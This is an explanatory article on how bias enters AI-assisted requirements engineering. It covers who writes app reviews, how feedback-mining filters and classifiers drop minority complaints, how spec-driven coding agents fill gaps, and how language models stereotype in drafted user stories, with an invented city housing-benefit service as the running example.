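# Bias in AI Tools for Software Requirements: Where It Enters, How It Is Managed and What It Does to the Software

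## How software requirements are written and what AI tools now do

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people work out what a system has to do and write it down. A requirement is a statement of what the system must do, or of a quality or limit it must respect. A specification is the organised set of requirements from which developers design, build and test the system. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, through interviews, workshops and long documents. Large language models (models trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text) can now do much of it, including summarising users' complaints, playing the part of invented users and drafting whole specifications. They can also introduce bias at this early stage, before there is any code to inspect.

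The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 defines what makes a good requirement, and *Generative AI-Augmented Requirements Engineering* (Pinciroli, 2026) uses it as the benchmark for a planned review of the field. A single requirement has to be necessary, appropriate, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct and conforming. A set of requirements has to be complete, consistent, feasible, comprehensible and able to be validated. Fairness appears on neither list. The completeness criterion may not cover it, because completeness is hard to judge except against needs that somebody thought to raise. A specification can therefore leave out a whole group of users and still look finished.

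Many teams write requirements as user stories, one-sentence requirements of the form "As a [role], I want [function], so that [reason]". Take an invented case, a city that wants to put its application for housing benefit online. Three plausible stories:

- As an applicant, I want to photograph my payslips and tenancy agreement with my phone, so that I do not have to bring copies to the office.
- As an applicant, I want a text message when the city has decided, so that I know whether I can pay next month's rent.
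- As a caseworker, I want incomplete applications in a separate list, so that I can ask for the missing papers.

Each of these stories is fine on its own, but together they describe a service for people with smartphones. The missing story is something like "As an applicant without a smartphone, I want to apply from a library computer or on paper, so that I can claim the same benefit". This story is easy to forget because the people who would ask for it are not in the places where a city looks for opinions about its apps.

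### The four activities

Elicitation means finding out what users and other affected people need from a system. It traditionally relies on interviews and observation. A language model can instead use app reviews, forum posts, existing documents and regulations to produce a summary of complaints or a list of candidate requirements. It can also stand in for the people who would be interviewed. Arora, Grundy and Abdelrazek (2023), in *Advancing Requirements Engineering through Generative AI*, worked with a real app that reminds patients with type 2 diabetes to keep active. Their sample prompt contains a persona, a short description of an invented user who represents a group of real ones: Jane Doe, 65, female, retired, living in Canada. The model has to answer as Jane and list her requirements, with a reason for each. They used GPT-3.5, so the quality of the answers is out of date, but the set-up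 still illustrates the method well. They also point out that elicitation without AI already falls short in representing users of different ages, genders, cultures, languages and abilities.

In analysis, the raw list of requirements is checked for conflicts and gaps, and priorities are set. An AI tool for this step takes the candidate requirements, sometimes with records of past projects, and produces a ranking or a set of flagged contradictions. *Reconsidering Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that optimises for functional performance and ranks usability lower on the assumption that it matters less. In the housing case, a tool that ranks needs by how many people mentioned them would also give a low rank to the need of the applicant without a smartphone, if that need was on the list at all.

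In the specification activity, someone turns notes into a fixed form, such as user stories or templated sentences. One common template is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which forces each requirement into a pattern such as "When [event], the system shall [action]". Arora and colleagues show a prompt that asks for an EARS version of "The patients should not receive notifications when busy". Their example output is "When patient is driving, ActApp shall not send notifications." This version is tidier and much easier to test, but it is a different requirement. A patient who is at work or feeding a grandchild is also busy, and the new version no longer covers them, although nobody decided to exclude them.

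Validation checks whether the document describes the system people need. Tools for this step take the finished document and produce questions or a checklist. The most elaborate current example is the optional requirements check that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, added in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In outline, according to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model rewrites vague requirements into testable ones, then translates each into formal logic several times. A reasoning engine groups the translations that mean the same thing. If nearly all of them agree, the tool accepts the majority reading. If there are two or so competing readings, the developer gets a question with two possible answers, such as whether "remove the record" means deleting the record or only hiding it from users. If the translations vary widely, the requirement needs rewording. The engine also searches the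 finished logic for contradictions and for situations that no rule covers.

Comparing translations is good at catching ambiguity but less obviously good at catching bias, because an assumption that every translation shares (say, that all applicants have phones) produces no disagreement and so no question. The rewriting step has a better chance because it starts from success and looks for what could prevent it. In the photo story, one obstacle is that the applicant has no phone. The published example, however, is about deleting a property from a rental platform, and its three added requirements cover active leases, a property that does not exist and a cancelled confirmation. All three are states of the software, and none is about who is using it. Kiro's engineers say that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, but the user here is the developer, who may also let a model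 pick the answers, and not the tenant who needs the benefit.

### Tools that write the specification and then the code

A coding agent is a language model that can edit, run and test code largely on its own. Developers first steered agents by chat, and the record of what they wanted was lost when the chat ended. In spec-driven development, the agent first writes a specification and then builds the software from it. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these files, 92% first appeared in 2026. A single automated account produced 13,749 of the repositories, so the count overstates how many people work this way, but their number has still grown.

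GitHub publishes one of the main tools, Spec Kit. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes a process with four phases. The developer briefly describes what to build and why, and the agent writes a detailed specification, produces a technical plan, splits the plan into tasks and carries them out. Kiro works similarly. According to Kiro's *Specs* documentation, the agent writes separate files for requirements, design and tasks, and can then run all the tasks in one go, with independent ones in parallel. The requirements follow the pattern in Kiro's *Feature Specs*, "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". A third tool, Tessl, takes this approach furthest. According to *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), developers edit only the specification and Tessl regenerates the code.

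Suppose the city's developer types "build an online application for housing benefit" into one of these tools. The model has to guess everything the sentence leaves out. GitHub says that a request as vague as "add photo sharing to my app" leaves potentially thousands of requirements unstated, and that developers often discover the wrong guesses only deep into the build. Spec Kit's drafting command can mark at most three points for the developer to clarify, according to the copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify, and the model makes informed guesses about most other details. The developer can run a separate command to get further questions. The guesses are also unstable. Kiro's engineers cite experiments by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which underspecified prompts were about twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording.

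So the draft contains the three stories about phones and papers but not the fourth. The developer might notice this when reading it, though how often that happens is doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make such tools, and most of the other 13 read specifications only in part or handed the review to another agent. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where teams did the review. In a sample of 266 active and popular repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single recorded author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to particular lines. These records show little sign of a second human reader, but public repositories do not show what people discuss in meetings, and a city's contractor may well be more careful than an open-source project.

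The automatic checks are unlikely to catch this kind of mistake. Spec Kit's last step, as described in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, compares the code with the specification, the plan and the task list, and adds tasks until it finds no gaps. It does not count a need that never reached the specification as a gap. Tests that the agent derives from the specification miss such a need too. Agarwal and colleagues warn more generally that if one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can spread to all three.

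A person's opportunities to intervene depend on the tool and the workflow chosen. Kiro's standard workflow stops for approval between phases. Its *Quick Spec* mode asks questions at the start and then writes all three files without stopping, but Kiro's documentation recommends the reviewed workflow for high-stakes systems, which surely include housing benefit. GitHub offers a shorter path for smaller features that skips the clarification, checklist and consistency steps. OpenSpec, the tool used for most of the files in the repository sample, requires no approval.

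However, a tenants' association or an accessibility officer could read a written specification, unlike a chat log or ten thousand lines of code. Some of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found that reading the agent's draft helped them notice what they had not yet decided. Omissions are easier to see than they used to be, provided that someone who would recognise them reads the specification.

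### What counts as bias, and as fair treatment

Bias here means either representation bias or stereotyping. Representation bias is a mismatch between the people reflected in the data or output and the people the system will serve. The housing draft has it, because its applicants all own smartphones. Stereotyping means attaching traits, roles or needs to people because of their group, as when a tool asked for an elderly applicant repeatedly produces a confused widow who needs her son's help. Fixing representation bias can introduce stereotyping, for example when the elderly persona added to a specification is a caricature.

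Warnings about both are common in the literature on AI and requirements. Arora and colleagues list bias from training data or flawed past projects among the threats, and Abbasi and colleagues argue that biased data can skew how a tool interprets and ranks what people ask for. These arguments are based on experience and earlier papers, not on measurements of the effect.

Measuring it requires a definition of fair treatment, and there are many. Two are enough here. Both refer to a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability that should not change how a person is treated unless there is a justified reason. Demographic parity compares groups:

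P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B)

The probability of approval has to be the same in both groups. Counterfactual consistency compares each person with an altered copy:

f(x, a) = f(x, a′)

Here f is the program that decides, a is the applicant's protected attribute, a′ is a different value of that attribute, and x is the rest of the application (income, rent, household size). Changing only "female" to "male" must not change the decision.

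Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the program approves everyone whose rent exceeds 40% of income and does not use sex in the decision. It satisfies counterfactual consistency. If 60 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men meet the rent rule, it fails demographic parity by 15 percentage points, which may be right for a benefit that is supposed to follow need. Now suppose the program keeps the rent rule for women but approves 60 in every 100 men by lottery. Parity holds, but counterfactual consistency fails because changing a man's recorded sex can change his decision. Because x can contain proxies for the protected attribute, a rule about postcodes may track ethnicity closely and still satisfy counterfactual consistency. A supplement for disabled tenants fails that test with good reason, since it is meant to depend on disability.

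Both formulas also count only people who applied, so they leave out the tenant without a smartphone. The city could meet both conditions exactly and still shut that tenant out, which is why testing the finished program cannot replace examining the requirements.

### Two literatures that share a vocabulary

Papers on "AI and requirements" cover two different topics. Some study AI as a tool for writing the requirements of any software, even a plain web form. Others study how to write requirements for software that itself contains AI. A city using a model to draft its user stories is an example of the first. If the city wants a model to score applications for fraud, stating the error rates it will tolerate for different groups falls under the second, even if a person writes every word.

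Results from research on using AI to write requirements do not automatically apply to research on writing requirements for AI systems, or the reverse, and a paper's title often does not make clear which it covers. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 355 papers on how to build agents and excludes work that only uses agents to do software engineering. Of its five development stages, requirements has the smallest share of contributions. The diabetes app of Arora and colleagues involves both kinds of research, since a language model drafts requirements for a product that has its own machine-learning component. Pinciroli observes that existing reviews of AI tools for requirements concentrate on the supported activities, the models and the prompting methods, and that none focuses mainly on the resulting specifications and what happens to them afterwards.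 This gap matters for bias because people are harmed at that later stage.

### Where bias can enter

In the housing application, bias can first enter through the feedback. If the city feeds its tool app-store reviews, the feedback comes only from people who already use apps. The model then fills gaps in the prompt using patterns from its training data, including the kind of applicant who appears there most often. Personas can add stereotypes, or give the impression that somebody has consulted older tenants when nobody has. Ranking can drop a need that few people voiced, and a template can narrow a need, as with the patient who was busy but not driving. A reviewer may skim the draft, or may read every line and share its assumptions. The person or agent who builds from the specification still has to guess at what it leaves out, such as whether the form will accept an applicant with no mobile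 number.

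## Whose feedback the tools read

Suppose the city has been running its housing-benefit app for six months and wants to know what to improve. It has thousands of app reviews, plus posts on a local forum and complaints on social media, more than anyone has time to read. Feedback-mining tools turn these into a short list of candidate requirements. *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (Maalej, Biryuk and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. The tool collects the posts, cleans and filters them, and sorts them into types such as bug reports and feature requests. It then groups posts on the same topic, summarises each group and ranks the groups, often by the number of posts. Language models can do most of this work, and *From Online User Feedback to Requirements* (2025) evaluates small ones that both sort the feedback and write requirements from it.

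A need can drop out at any of these steps, usually without leaving a trace in the final list.

### Who posts

In December 2019, Tizard, Rietz and Blincoe surveyed 1,040 software users for *Voice of the Users*. Only 31% had ever written feedback on an app store, a product forum (a site where users discuss one product or company) or social media, and 78% of those who had used only one of these channels. A team that reads only app reviews misses about four in ten of the people who write feedback.

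| Share who had written feedback | App stores | Product forums | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (571) | 20.3% | 18.0% | 8.2% |
| Women (454) | 14.5% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Under 18 (61) | 6.6% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Aged 35 to 44 (50) | 34% | 28% | 26% |

The difference between men and women is statistically significant on app stores and forums but not on social media. On app stores it is modest overall but larger for feature requests, the most obvious raw material for new requirements. Among people who had reviewed apps, 27% of men and 18% of women had requested a feature. That is about 31 of all 571 men (5.4%) and 12 of all 454 women (2.6%), though these counts are small. Women who wrote reviews reported bugs more often than men did. People who had worked in the software industry were also more likely to review apps than everyone else (27% against 16%), so some of the reviews developers read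 come from other people with industry experience.

The age figures are much weaker. The peak at 35 to 44 comes from 50 people, and only 44 respondents were over 55. Students made up 62% of the sample, because many respondents came from a participant pool at a German university. A survey like this provides very little evidence about elderly tenants. It also relies on what people remember doing.

The gender gap also varies by country. Tizard and colleagues cite a study by Guzman and colleagues, who guessed the gender of reviewers in Apple's store from their usernames. Men wrote 57% of the reviews overall, but 83% in India and a third in Australia. In *Do User Backgrounds Matter?*, Fischer, Tabbassum and Guzmán (2024) analysed 2,911 tweets and Apple reviews and found that the effect of gender on what people write about depends on where they live, so a correction for gender that works in one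 country may be wrong in another.

To find out why people stay silent, Tizard, Rietz and colleagues ran a second survey, of 936 people, for the extended version of *Voice of the Users*. For app stores, 78% agreed with each of the three most common reasons: they would look for an existing answer, they would look for another app, or they expected a fix to take too long. The second reason is less relevant here because a tenant cannot switch to another city's housing benefit, but the other two probably apply. Women were more likely than men to say they had not known that a review could lead to improvements (55% against 41%) and that they found app stores confusing (22% against 17%). This sample was even younger, with one person over 55.

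The two surveys also suggest that no single channel is the right one to read. The most common reason for writing an app review was to show appreciation (65%), while on forums it was to get help (70%). A team trying to find where users get stuck would learn more from the forums, but women post there at less than half the rate of men.

### What the filter removes

Raw feedback is messy, so tools usually start by discarding some of it. Rezaei Nasab, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Concerns in App Reviews*, collected 18.0 million reviews of 108 Android apps that use AI. They removed reviews that had fewer than four words or were not in English, which left 9.5 million. Arony, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Inclusiveness-Related User Feedback in Mobile Applications*, cut some 9 million reviews to 3.7 million by dropping empty posts and those under three words. Most of the short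 reviews presumably said "great app" or something similar, but these filters would also remove a complaint such as "No Arabic".

The language filter can also remove complaints about missing language support. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues still found this to be one of the six main complaints in the remaining reviews. One reviewer asked in English for Urdu support because many people read and write only Urdu. The filter would have deleted any review those people wrote themselves.

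According to *Zero-shot Bilingual App Reviews Mining with Large Language Models* (2023), most work on analysing reviews concentrates on English. A team can first translate reviews written in other languages, but Maalej and colleagues warn that translation quality differs a lot between languages and that translation is unavailable for some.

Newer models may make the language filter unnecessary. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) reports that GPT-4o classified passages about equally well in all 24 official EU languages with the same prompt. However, the passages came from translated privacy policies, which are formal and correctly spelled. Reviews typed in anger and haste are a harder test, and neither Urdu nor Arabic is an official EU language. *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026) is closer to the city's problem because it covers a model that reads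 German app reviews with English instructions. It includes no comparison with German instructions, so the effect of mixing the two languages remains unknown. Its reviews also came in the store's "most relevant" order, so the store's algorithm had already made a first selection.

Some tools also filter for quality, removing posts that are ambiguous, offensive or probably fake. There is good reason for this, since Maalej and colleagues cite evidence that standard classifiers accept many fake reviews as genuine bug reports. But they also point out that ambiguous feedback may come from people who are not native speakers, and a strict quality filter would affect them most.

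### Sorting, and the effect of dialect

How a tool sorts a post determines which team, if any, sees it. Researchers measure the accuracy of sorting with precision (the share of posts put in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of posts belonging there that the tool finds). F1 combines the two in a score from 0 to 1. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.74 for open models that sorted feedback by type of request. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt raised the average from 0.59 to 0.68. Maalej and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.85 when sorting 6,000 English reviews into only three categories. The best models of late 2026 are probably better than any of these, but an average score does not show whether the errors fall evenly on all users.

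Evidence from general text suggests that language models can label the same message differently depending on its dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares the sentiment labels (positive, negative and so on) that six models gave to the same posts in African American English and in standard American English. Rewording a post can change its label for reasons unrelated to dialect, so the main comparison keeps only posts whose label stayed the same after translation into another language and back. The two versions of these posts got different labels in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model.

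*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that a GPT-based emotion classifier wrongly detected disgust 2.9 times as often in text dense with African American English as in other text. The ratio was 2.3 for a model adapted to the dialect, so adaptation helped a little.

Neither study used app reviews, and the effect of such errors on a list of requirements is hard to predict. Maalej and colleagues suggest giving higher priority to topics with more negative sentiment. A tool that misclassifies ordinary dialect as angry might therefore move these users' complaints up the list, while a filter that misclassifies it as offensive could delete them. In both cases, the users' dialect would unintentionally affect what gets built.

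### Grouping and ranking

Next, the tool converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups posts with similar numbers. Rare complaints are easily lost at this step. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues sorted about 92,000 reviews into ten groups, discarded two because their members had too little in common, and named the others by reading the 30 most typical reviews in each. This is a sensible way to find the main themes, but an unusual complaint ends up either in a discarded group or at the edge of a group named for its most typical reviews. The researchers acknowledge that using more groups might have brought out more of the rarer concerns.

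Summaries can also hide a complaint. Arony and colleagues quote a blind user who could not register with Discord, a messaging app, because it required users to solve a visual puzzle to prove they were human. If this complaint were one of 400 posts about registration problems, a one-sentence summary would most likely be "users have trouble signing up", and a developer could fix the most common cause without changing the puzzle.

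Maalej and colleagues list four criteria for the ranking: the number of reviews, low ratings or negative sentiment, "thumbs up" votes from other users, and a sudden rise over time. They justify the first by saying that a topic with more reviews probably concerns more users, but that holds only if the people who write reviews resemble the people who use the app. The last criterion favours new bugs over barriers that have existed since launch. The rating and vote criteria may favour serious complaints. Tjikhoeri, Olson and Guzmán (2024), in *The Best Ends by the Best Means*, found that reviews raising ethical concerns such as discrimination or privacy had lower ratings and more votes than other reviews. Such reviews do poorly on the first criterion because they are rare. In a first random sample of 50 reviews, only one raised an ethical concern.

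Most published tools show these counts to a person and leave the decision to them. Maalej and colleagues advise comparing the counts with workshops and market studies. A spec-driven agent that takes the top five topics and starts building would skip that comparison.

### Classifiers that look for fairness complaints

If complaints about unfairness are too rare to rank highly, a team can search for them directly. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues built a classifier to do this. They expanded the keywords "fair", "discrimination" and "bias" into a list of 21 and labelled a set of matching reviews by hand, which gave 1,132 fairness complaints and 1,473 other reviews. They defined fairness broadly, including complaints from Android users who want the emojis that iPhone users have as well as from people who believe an app banned them because of their race. Of the ten models they tried, they chose a simple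 statistical one with an average precision of 85% and recall of 70%. They applied the version from its best test run, which had a precision of 94%, to all 9.5 million reviews, and it flagged 91,974, just under 1%.

To check this result, they read 400 flagged and 400 unflagged reviews and calculated a recall of 95%. That is much too high, because the full set had about a hundred times as many unflagged reviews as flagged ones. A recall of 95% in the sample implies that 18 of the 400 unflagged reviews, or 4.5%, were fairness complaints that the classifier had missed. If the same share of all 9.4 million unflagged reviews are complaints, the classifier missed roughly 420,000 and found 82,000, a recall of about 16%. This estimate is rough because it rests on 18 reviews, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 23%. Still, a city that relied on such a tool would see a minority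 of the complaints and might believe it had seen nearly all of them.

Arony and colleagues tested their approach on a more realistic mix. They labelled about 23,000 posts on 50 popular apps for signs that users felt excluded because they belonged to some group, such as owners of old phones. About 15% of the Reddit posts, 8% of the Google Play reviews and under 1% of the posts on X showed such signs. They then gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long overtaken, a test set of 1,000 posts, of which 5% were about exclusion. With plain instructions it found 61% of these, and 92% of the posts it flagged were correct. After further training on labelled examples it found 78%, but only 28% of the posts it flagged were correct. It therefore found about 39 of the 50 complaints and raised about 100 false alarms. For a city, the extra complaints found may justify the false alarms,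 since someone can read the 139 flagged posts in an hour or two.

Another option is to collect feedback from places where people talk to each other rather than to the developer. Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2023), in *Along the Margins*, collected 459,523 posts from 586 Reddit communities for marginalised groups, such as disabled people, homeless people and people in the Global South. About 5% mentioned a large social platform. They labelled 2,201 of the posts that did, and 26% of those raised an ethical concern, most often discrimination or censorship. Their best classifier for these posts reached an F1 of 0.81.

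Many of these posts contain no request. In one, a woman who had lost a pregnancy wrote that she was angry at a Facebook feed full of pregnancy announcements. The researchers counted this as a concern about the platform. A tool looking for feature requests would almost certainly have discarded the post, although it suggests a requirement to let users mute a topic.

In the women's communities, 55% of the labelled posts raised a concern, against 10% in those for physically disabled people. This gap is not a reliable measure of how the groups' problems with software differ, because 106 of the 135 complaints about censorship concerned one moderator of one feminist forum, and many of the disabled people's posts were about how much they valued online contact. A housing service most needs to hear from people who are homeless or close to it, but Olson and colleagues found only seven communities for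 them, with about 1% of all the posts. They also labelled only posts in English.

Recall for all of these classifiers measures the share of posted complaints they find, so even a better model cannot pick up complaints that nobody posts. Suppose that 18% of the people with a problem write a review about it. This is a generous estimate, because it is the share of Tizard's respondents who had ever reviewed any app. If a classifier finds 61% of those reviews, the team hears from 11% of the people affected. A perfect classifier would raise this to 18%.

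### Weighting the reviews

Pollsters routinely correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the groups that answered too rarely. The same method works for reviews. Suppose two groups, A and B, each make up half of an app's users, but A writes 700 of 1,000 reviews and B writes 300. Need X appears in 20% of B's reviews and none of A's, while need Y appears in 15% of A's reviews and none of B's. The weight of each review is its group's share of the users divided by that group's share of the reviews.

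| | Reviews | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need X (group B) | 20% of 300 = 60 | 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 | 100 |
| Need Y (group A) | 15% of 700 = 105 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 | 75 |

Y ranks first by raw count, but X ranks first after weighting. The 70:30 split is plausible. If men and women used a product equally and posted at the forum rates that Tizard and colleagues found, men would make up 69% of those posting. At the app-store rates, the split would be 58:42, and Y would still lead the raw count, by about 87 reviews to 83.

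Weighting requires knowing who wrote each review, but app stores do not publish reviewers' age, gender or income. Maalej and colleagues recommend collecting such details where possible or extracting them from the text. Extraction involves guessing, with the dialect errors described above, and some users give no feedback because they want to remain anonymous. The city must also know the make-up of its users, including people who tried the app once and gave up. Small groups are a further problem because, if a group's weight is 20, a single odd review counts as 20 reviews.

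A deeper problem is that weighting uses the people in B who write reviews to represent those who don't. This is reasonable if the others are just too busy to write, but it fails if whatever keeps them from writing also creates their needs. Suppose a third of B has no smartphone. They write no reviews of the app, so the need for a paper form has a count of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 1.67. The weighted reviews of B's smartphone owners count on their behalf, so the list looks representative even though it omits this need. Less extreme cases are probably more common. Someone who finds the app store confusing may well find the benefit app confusing too, and is less likely to review it.

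Occasionally someone else posts on behalf of a person who gives no feedback. Arony and colleagues quote a post on X about a mother of nearly 91 whose fifteen-year-old Mac could not run the Zoom features she needed to join library and civic discussions. Most people in her position have no child who posts about it. A team can ask a model to invent such users, but an invented user has no experience of the service to report. To learn what applicants who give no feedback need, the city has to ask them or the caseworkers and librarians who help them with the form.

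## What language models add and leave out when they draft requirements

Suppose the city has consulted its caseworkers and librarians, and its developer now wants a model to draft the specification. What they said affects the draft only if the developer puts it in the prompt. If the prompt is only "build an online application for housing benefit", nearly all of the draft comes from the model's training.

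### How training data shapes a draft

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole draft is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(draft | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the draft. In the main stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to give a high probability to the words that come next in a very large collection of text. Wording that is common in that text becomes likely in the output, whether or not it suits the city's tenants.

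The way software picks tokens can exaggerate an imbalance in the training text. Suppose 80% of texts about online applications assume that the applicant has a smartphone. If the software picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, roughly 80% of drafts will assume this too. If it always picks the most probable token, all of them probably will. Many tools work in between, so a group that is uncommon in the training text can be even rarer in the drafts. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports an extreme case from general text, in which none of 22 models used neopronouns (such as "xe" or "ze") in sentences about occupations and stereotypes unless the prompt already contained them.

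After this stage, the company tunes the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output, which shifts the probabilities again and may overcorrect for bias. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories written by AI, summarises earlier research on fiction. Lucy and Bamman found that GPT-3 described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power. Spillner found that ChatGPT's stories had too many women in stereotypically female fields but also in some stereotypically male ones, perhaps because of tuning against bias. The training text alone is therefore a poor guide to which way a current model will be biased.

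The prompt also affects the output, mostly through the details it leaves out. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, asked ChatGPT for 40 stories about "a person" doing things like buying a car or applying for jobs. The person was "she" in 22 stories, "he" in 15, and had no pronoun in the other three. When they asked for a non-binary person instead, the character was close to a stereotype, with problems that were often about being non-binary, most frequently misgendering. People they interviewed suggested that the model should ask clarifying questions, but Spec Kit's limit of three marked questions per draft leaves little room for that.

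These were stories, but the city's one-sentence prompt similarly omits the country, the languages tenants speak, the devices they own and whether they can see the screen. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) names three ways to shift a model's cultural assumptions: training it on text from a particular culture, writing the prompt in another language, or naming the expected culture in the prompt. Only the last two are realistic for a city, and they require the developer to know which language to use or which culture to name.

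### Stereotyped statements and missing requirements

Suppose the draft contains this story: "As an elderly applicant, I want all messages to go to my son, so that I do not get confused." It is a bad requirement, but because it is written down, a reviewer can object to it, a script can search for "elderly", and a team can replace "elderly" with "young" to see whether the model still sends the messages to a relative.

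A missing requirement is hard to notice because the draft contains no text to object to. A draft that omits a way to apply without a smartphone, for example, doesn't state that people without smartphones may not apply. To notice the gap, a reader has to compare the draft with something outside it, such as a list of affected groups, a file of old complaints or personal experience of applying without a phone.

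Chance also affects which requirements a model includes. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025), a model drafted ethics requirements for a system that recognises Saudi Sign Language. One run produced a requirement that the training videos include women wearing hijabs and niqabs, and suggested minimum numbers for each. This is a good requirement because a face veil hides part of what such a system has to read. But neither the single model nor a version that used several cooperating models produced it consistently when the researchers repeated the prompt with a different random seed. A team that got one of the other drafts would have had no sign that anything was missing.

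If each story in a draft has a 2% chance of being about applicants without smartphones, a draft of ten stories has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of including at least one such story, and a draft of 50 has a 64% chance. This assumes that the stories are independent. Real drafts tend to repeat their main themes, so the benefit of a longer draft is probably smaller.

### Pronouns and the people who do the work

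The best-known early result on gender and requirements concerns developers, not users. In *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests*, Treude and Hata (2023) wrote a sentence for each of 56 software tasks, such as "As a software engineer, she elicits requirements." They used DeepL to translate the sentences into Finnish, which has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", and back into English, so DeepL had to select the English pronoun. They repeated this 100 times, changing the order of the tasks each time. "She" became "he" in 6% of the translations for eliciting requirements and 100% of those for testing.

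Despite the paper's title, DeepL never used "she" for elicitation. The other 94 translations were "he/she" or "he or she", and "she" appeared in only four of all 5,600. The low share of "he" did not extend to requirements work in general. DeepL used "he" in 88% of translations of "classifies requirements" and 99% of those of "identifies constraints". Treude and Hata suggest that DeepL linked "she" with tasks that involve talking to people. Their figures support this only weakly, because "has meetings" (83% "he") and "helps others" (91%) were both above the average of 80%.

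*Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in three later models. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat chose six people from groups of ten real GitHub profiles and gave each person one of the same 56 tasks. Across 3,000 decisions, and after allowing for what the biographies said, profiles with "she/her" were less likely than those with "he/him" to get requirements work instead of coding, the reverse of what the earlier paper's title suggests. Their ratio of requirements tasks to coding tasks was 0.46 times that of "he/him" profiles with GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 times with Claude and 0.03 times with DeepSeek. All three models were also far less likely to put people who used "they/them" on the team.

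Results of this kind depend heavily on wording. In Treude and Hata's first trials, a single task on its own always came back with "he", so even the 6% depends on the surrounding sentences. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, measured the effect of wording in six open models by asking for the likely pronoun of a person with, say, long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it read like a test question, and calculated how far the pronoun shares moved:

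shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If the pronoun shares go from 70% "he", 20% "she" and 10% "they" to 30%, 15% and 55%, the shift is ½ × (40 + 5 + 45), or 45 percentage points. Most of the models averaged a shift of about 50 points. Prompts that looked like a bias test produced more "they" and less "he". A model may therefore do well on a gender test and still make its usual assumptions when a developer asks for a benefits form.

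None of this measures bias in a specification. The pronoun tests are about who does the work, and a team of any make-up can write requirements that overlook the tenant without a smartphone.

### User stories from three models

*Leveraging LLMs for User Stories in AI Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) presents UStAI, a dataset of requirements that language models wrote as user stories from abstracts of research papers about AI. The researchers gave each abstract to Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's o1-mini, and prompted each model to act as a requirements engineer and write ten user stories. They then checked 1,260 stories from 42 abstracts for quality and ethical content. All the stories are for software that contains AI, so the results may not hold for software without it, such as a plain web form.

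The models wrote stories for a wide range of people, including a child with a history of aggression, and each covered about a hundred distinct roles. But 35% of Llama's stories and 27% of o1-mini's were for researchers, developers, analysts and others who build or study the system instead of using it. This is at least partly because the stories were drafted from research abstracts, which are written by researchers and are mostly about methods. A developer's technical brief would probably skew a draft the same way. Only seven of the 1,260 stories were for regulators.

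The models also added things nobody had asked for. One abstract, about wearable sensors that detect aggression in children with ADHD, did not mention privacy, but Gemini wrote a story for a privacy advocate who wants the children's data protected. Ethical principles appeared, at least by implication, in 33% of Gemini's stories, 20% of o1-mini's and 15% of Llama's. Gemini's stories covered nine of the 11 principles in a well-known survey of AI ethics guidelines. The principle of justice and fairness was among the three most frequent overall.

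The principles, ranked by how often they appeared, were in much the same order as in the survey. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.94 for Gemini, 0.84 for o1-mini and 0.75 for Llama. This would be expected if the models repeat the concerns that people write about most, though the guidelines and the models could also both be right about what matters. Repeating common concerns would do little to bring up needs that few documents discuss.

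Some of the ethical content was too vague to build. In one Gemini story, a developer wanted an interface that was "culturally sensitive and inclusive for diverse target groups". The story mentions inclusion but gives a programmer nothing specific to implement or test. When Yamani and colleagues asked Gemini to remove the ambiguity and then split the result, they got 11 stories, including ones for speakers of other languages, people who use screen readers, and people who need large touch targets or voice commands. Gemini could evidently produce these requirements but had not included them in the first draft.

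This kind of follow-up takes little effort, and Yamani and colleagues found that it worked better than making such demands in the initial prompt, which produced a less rounded first set of stories. But somebody has to spot the vague story. The follow-up also stays within that story's subject, here an app's interface, so it would probably not lead to a paper form.

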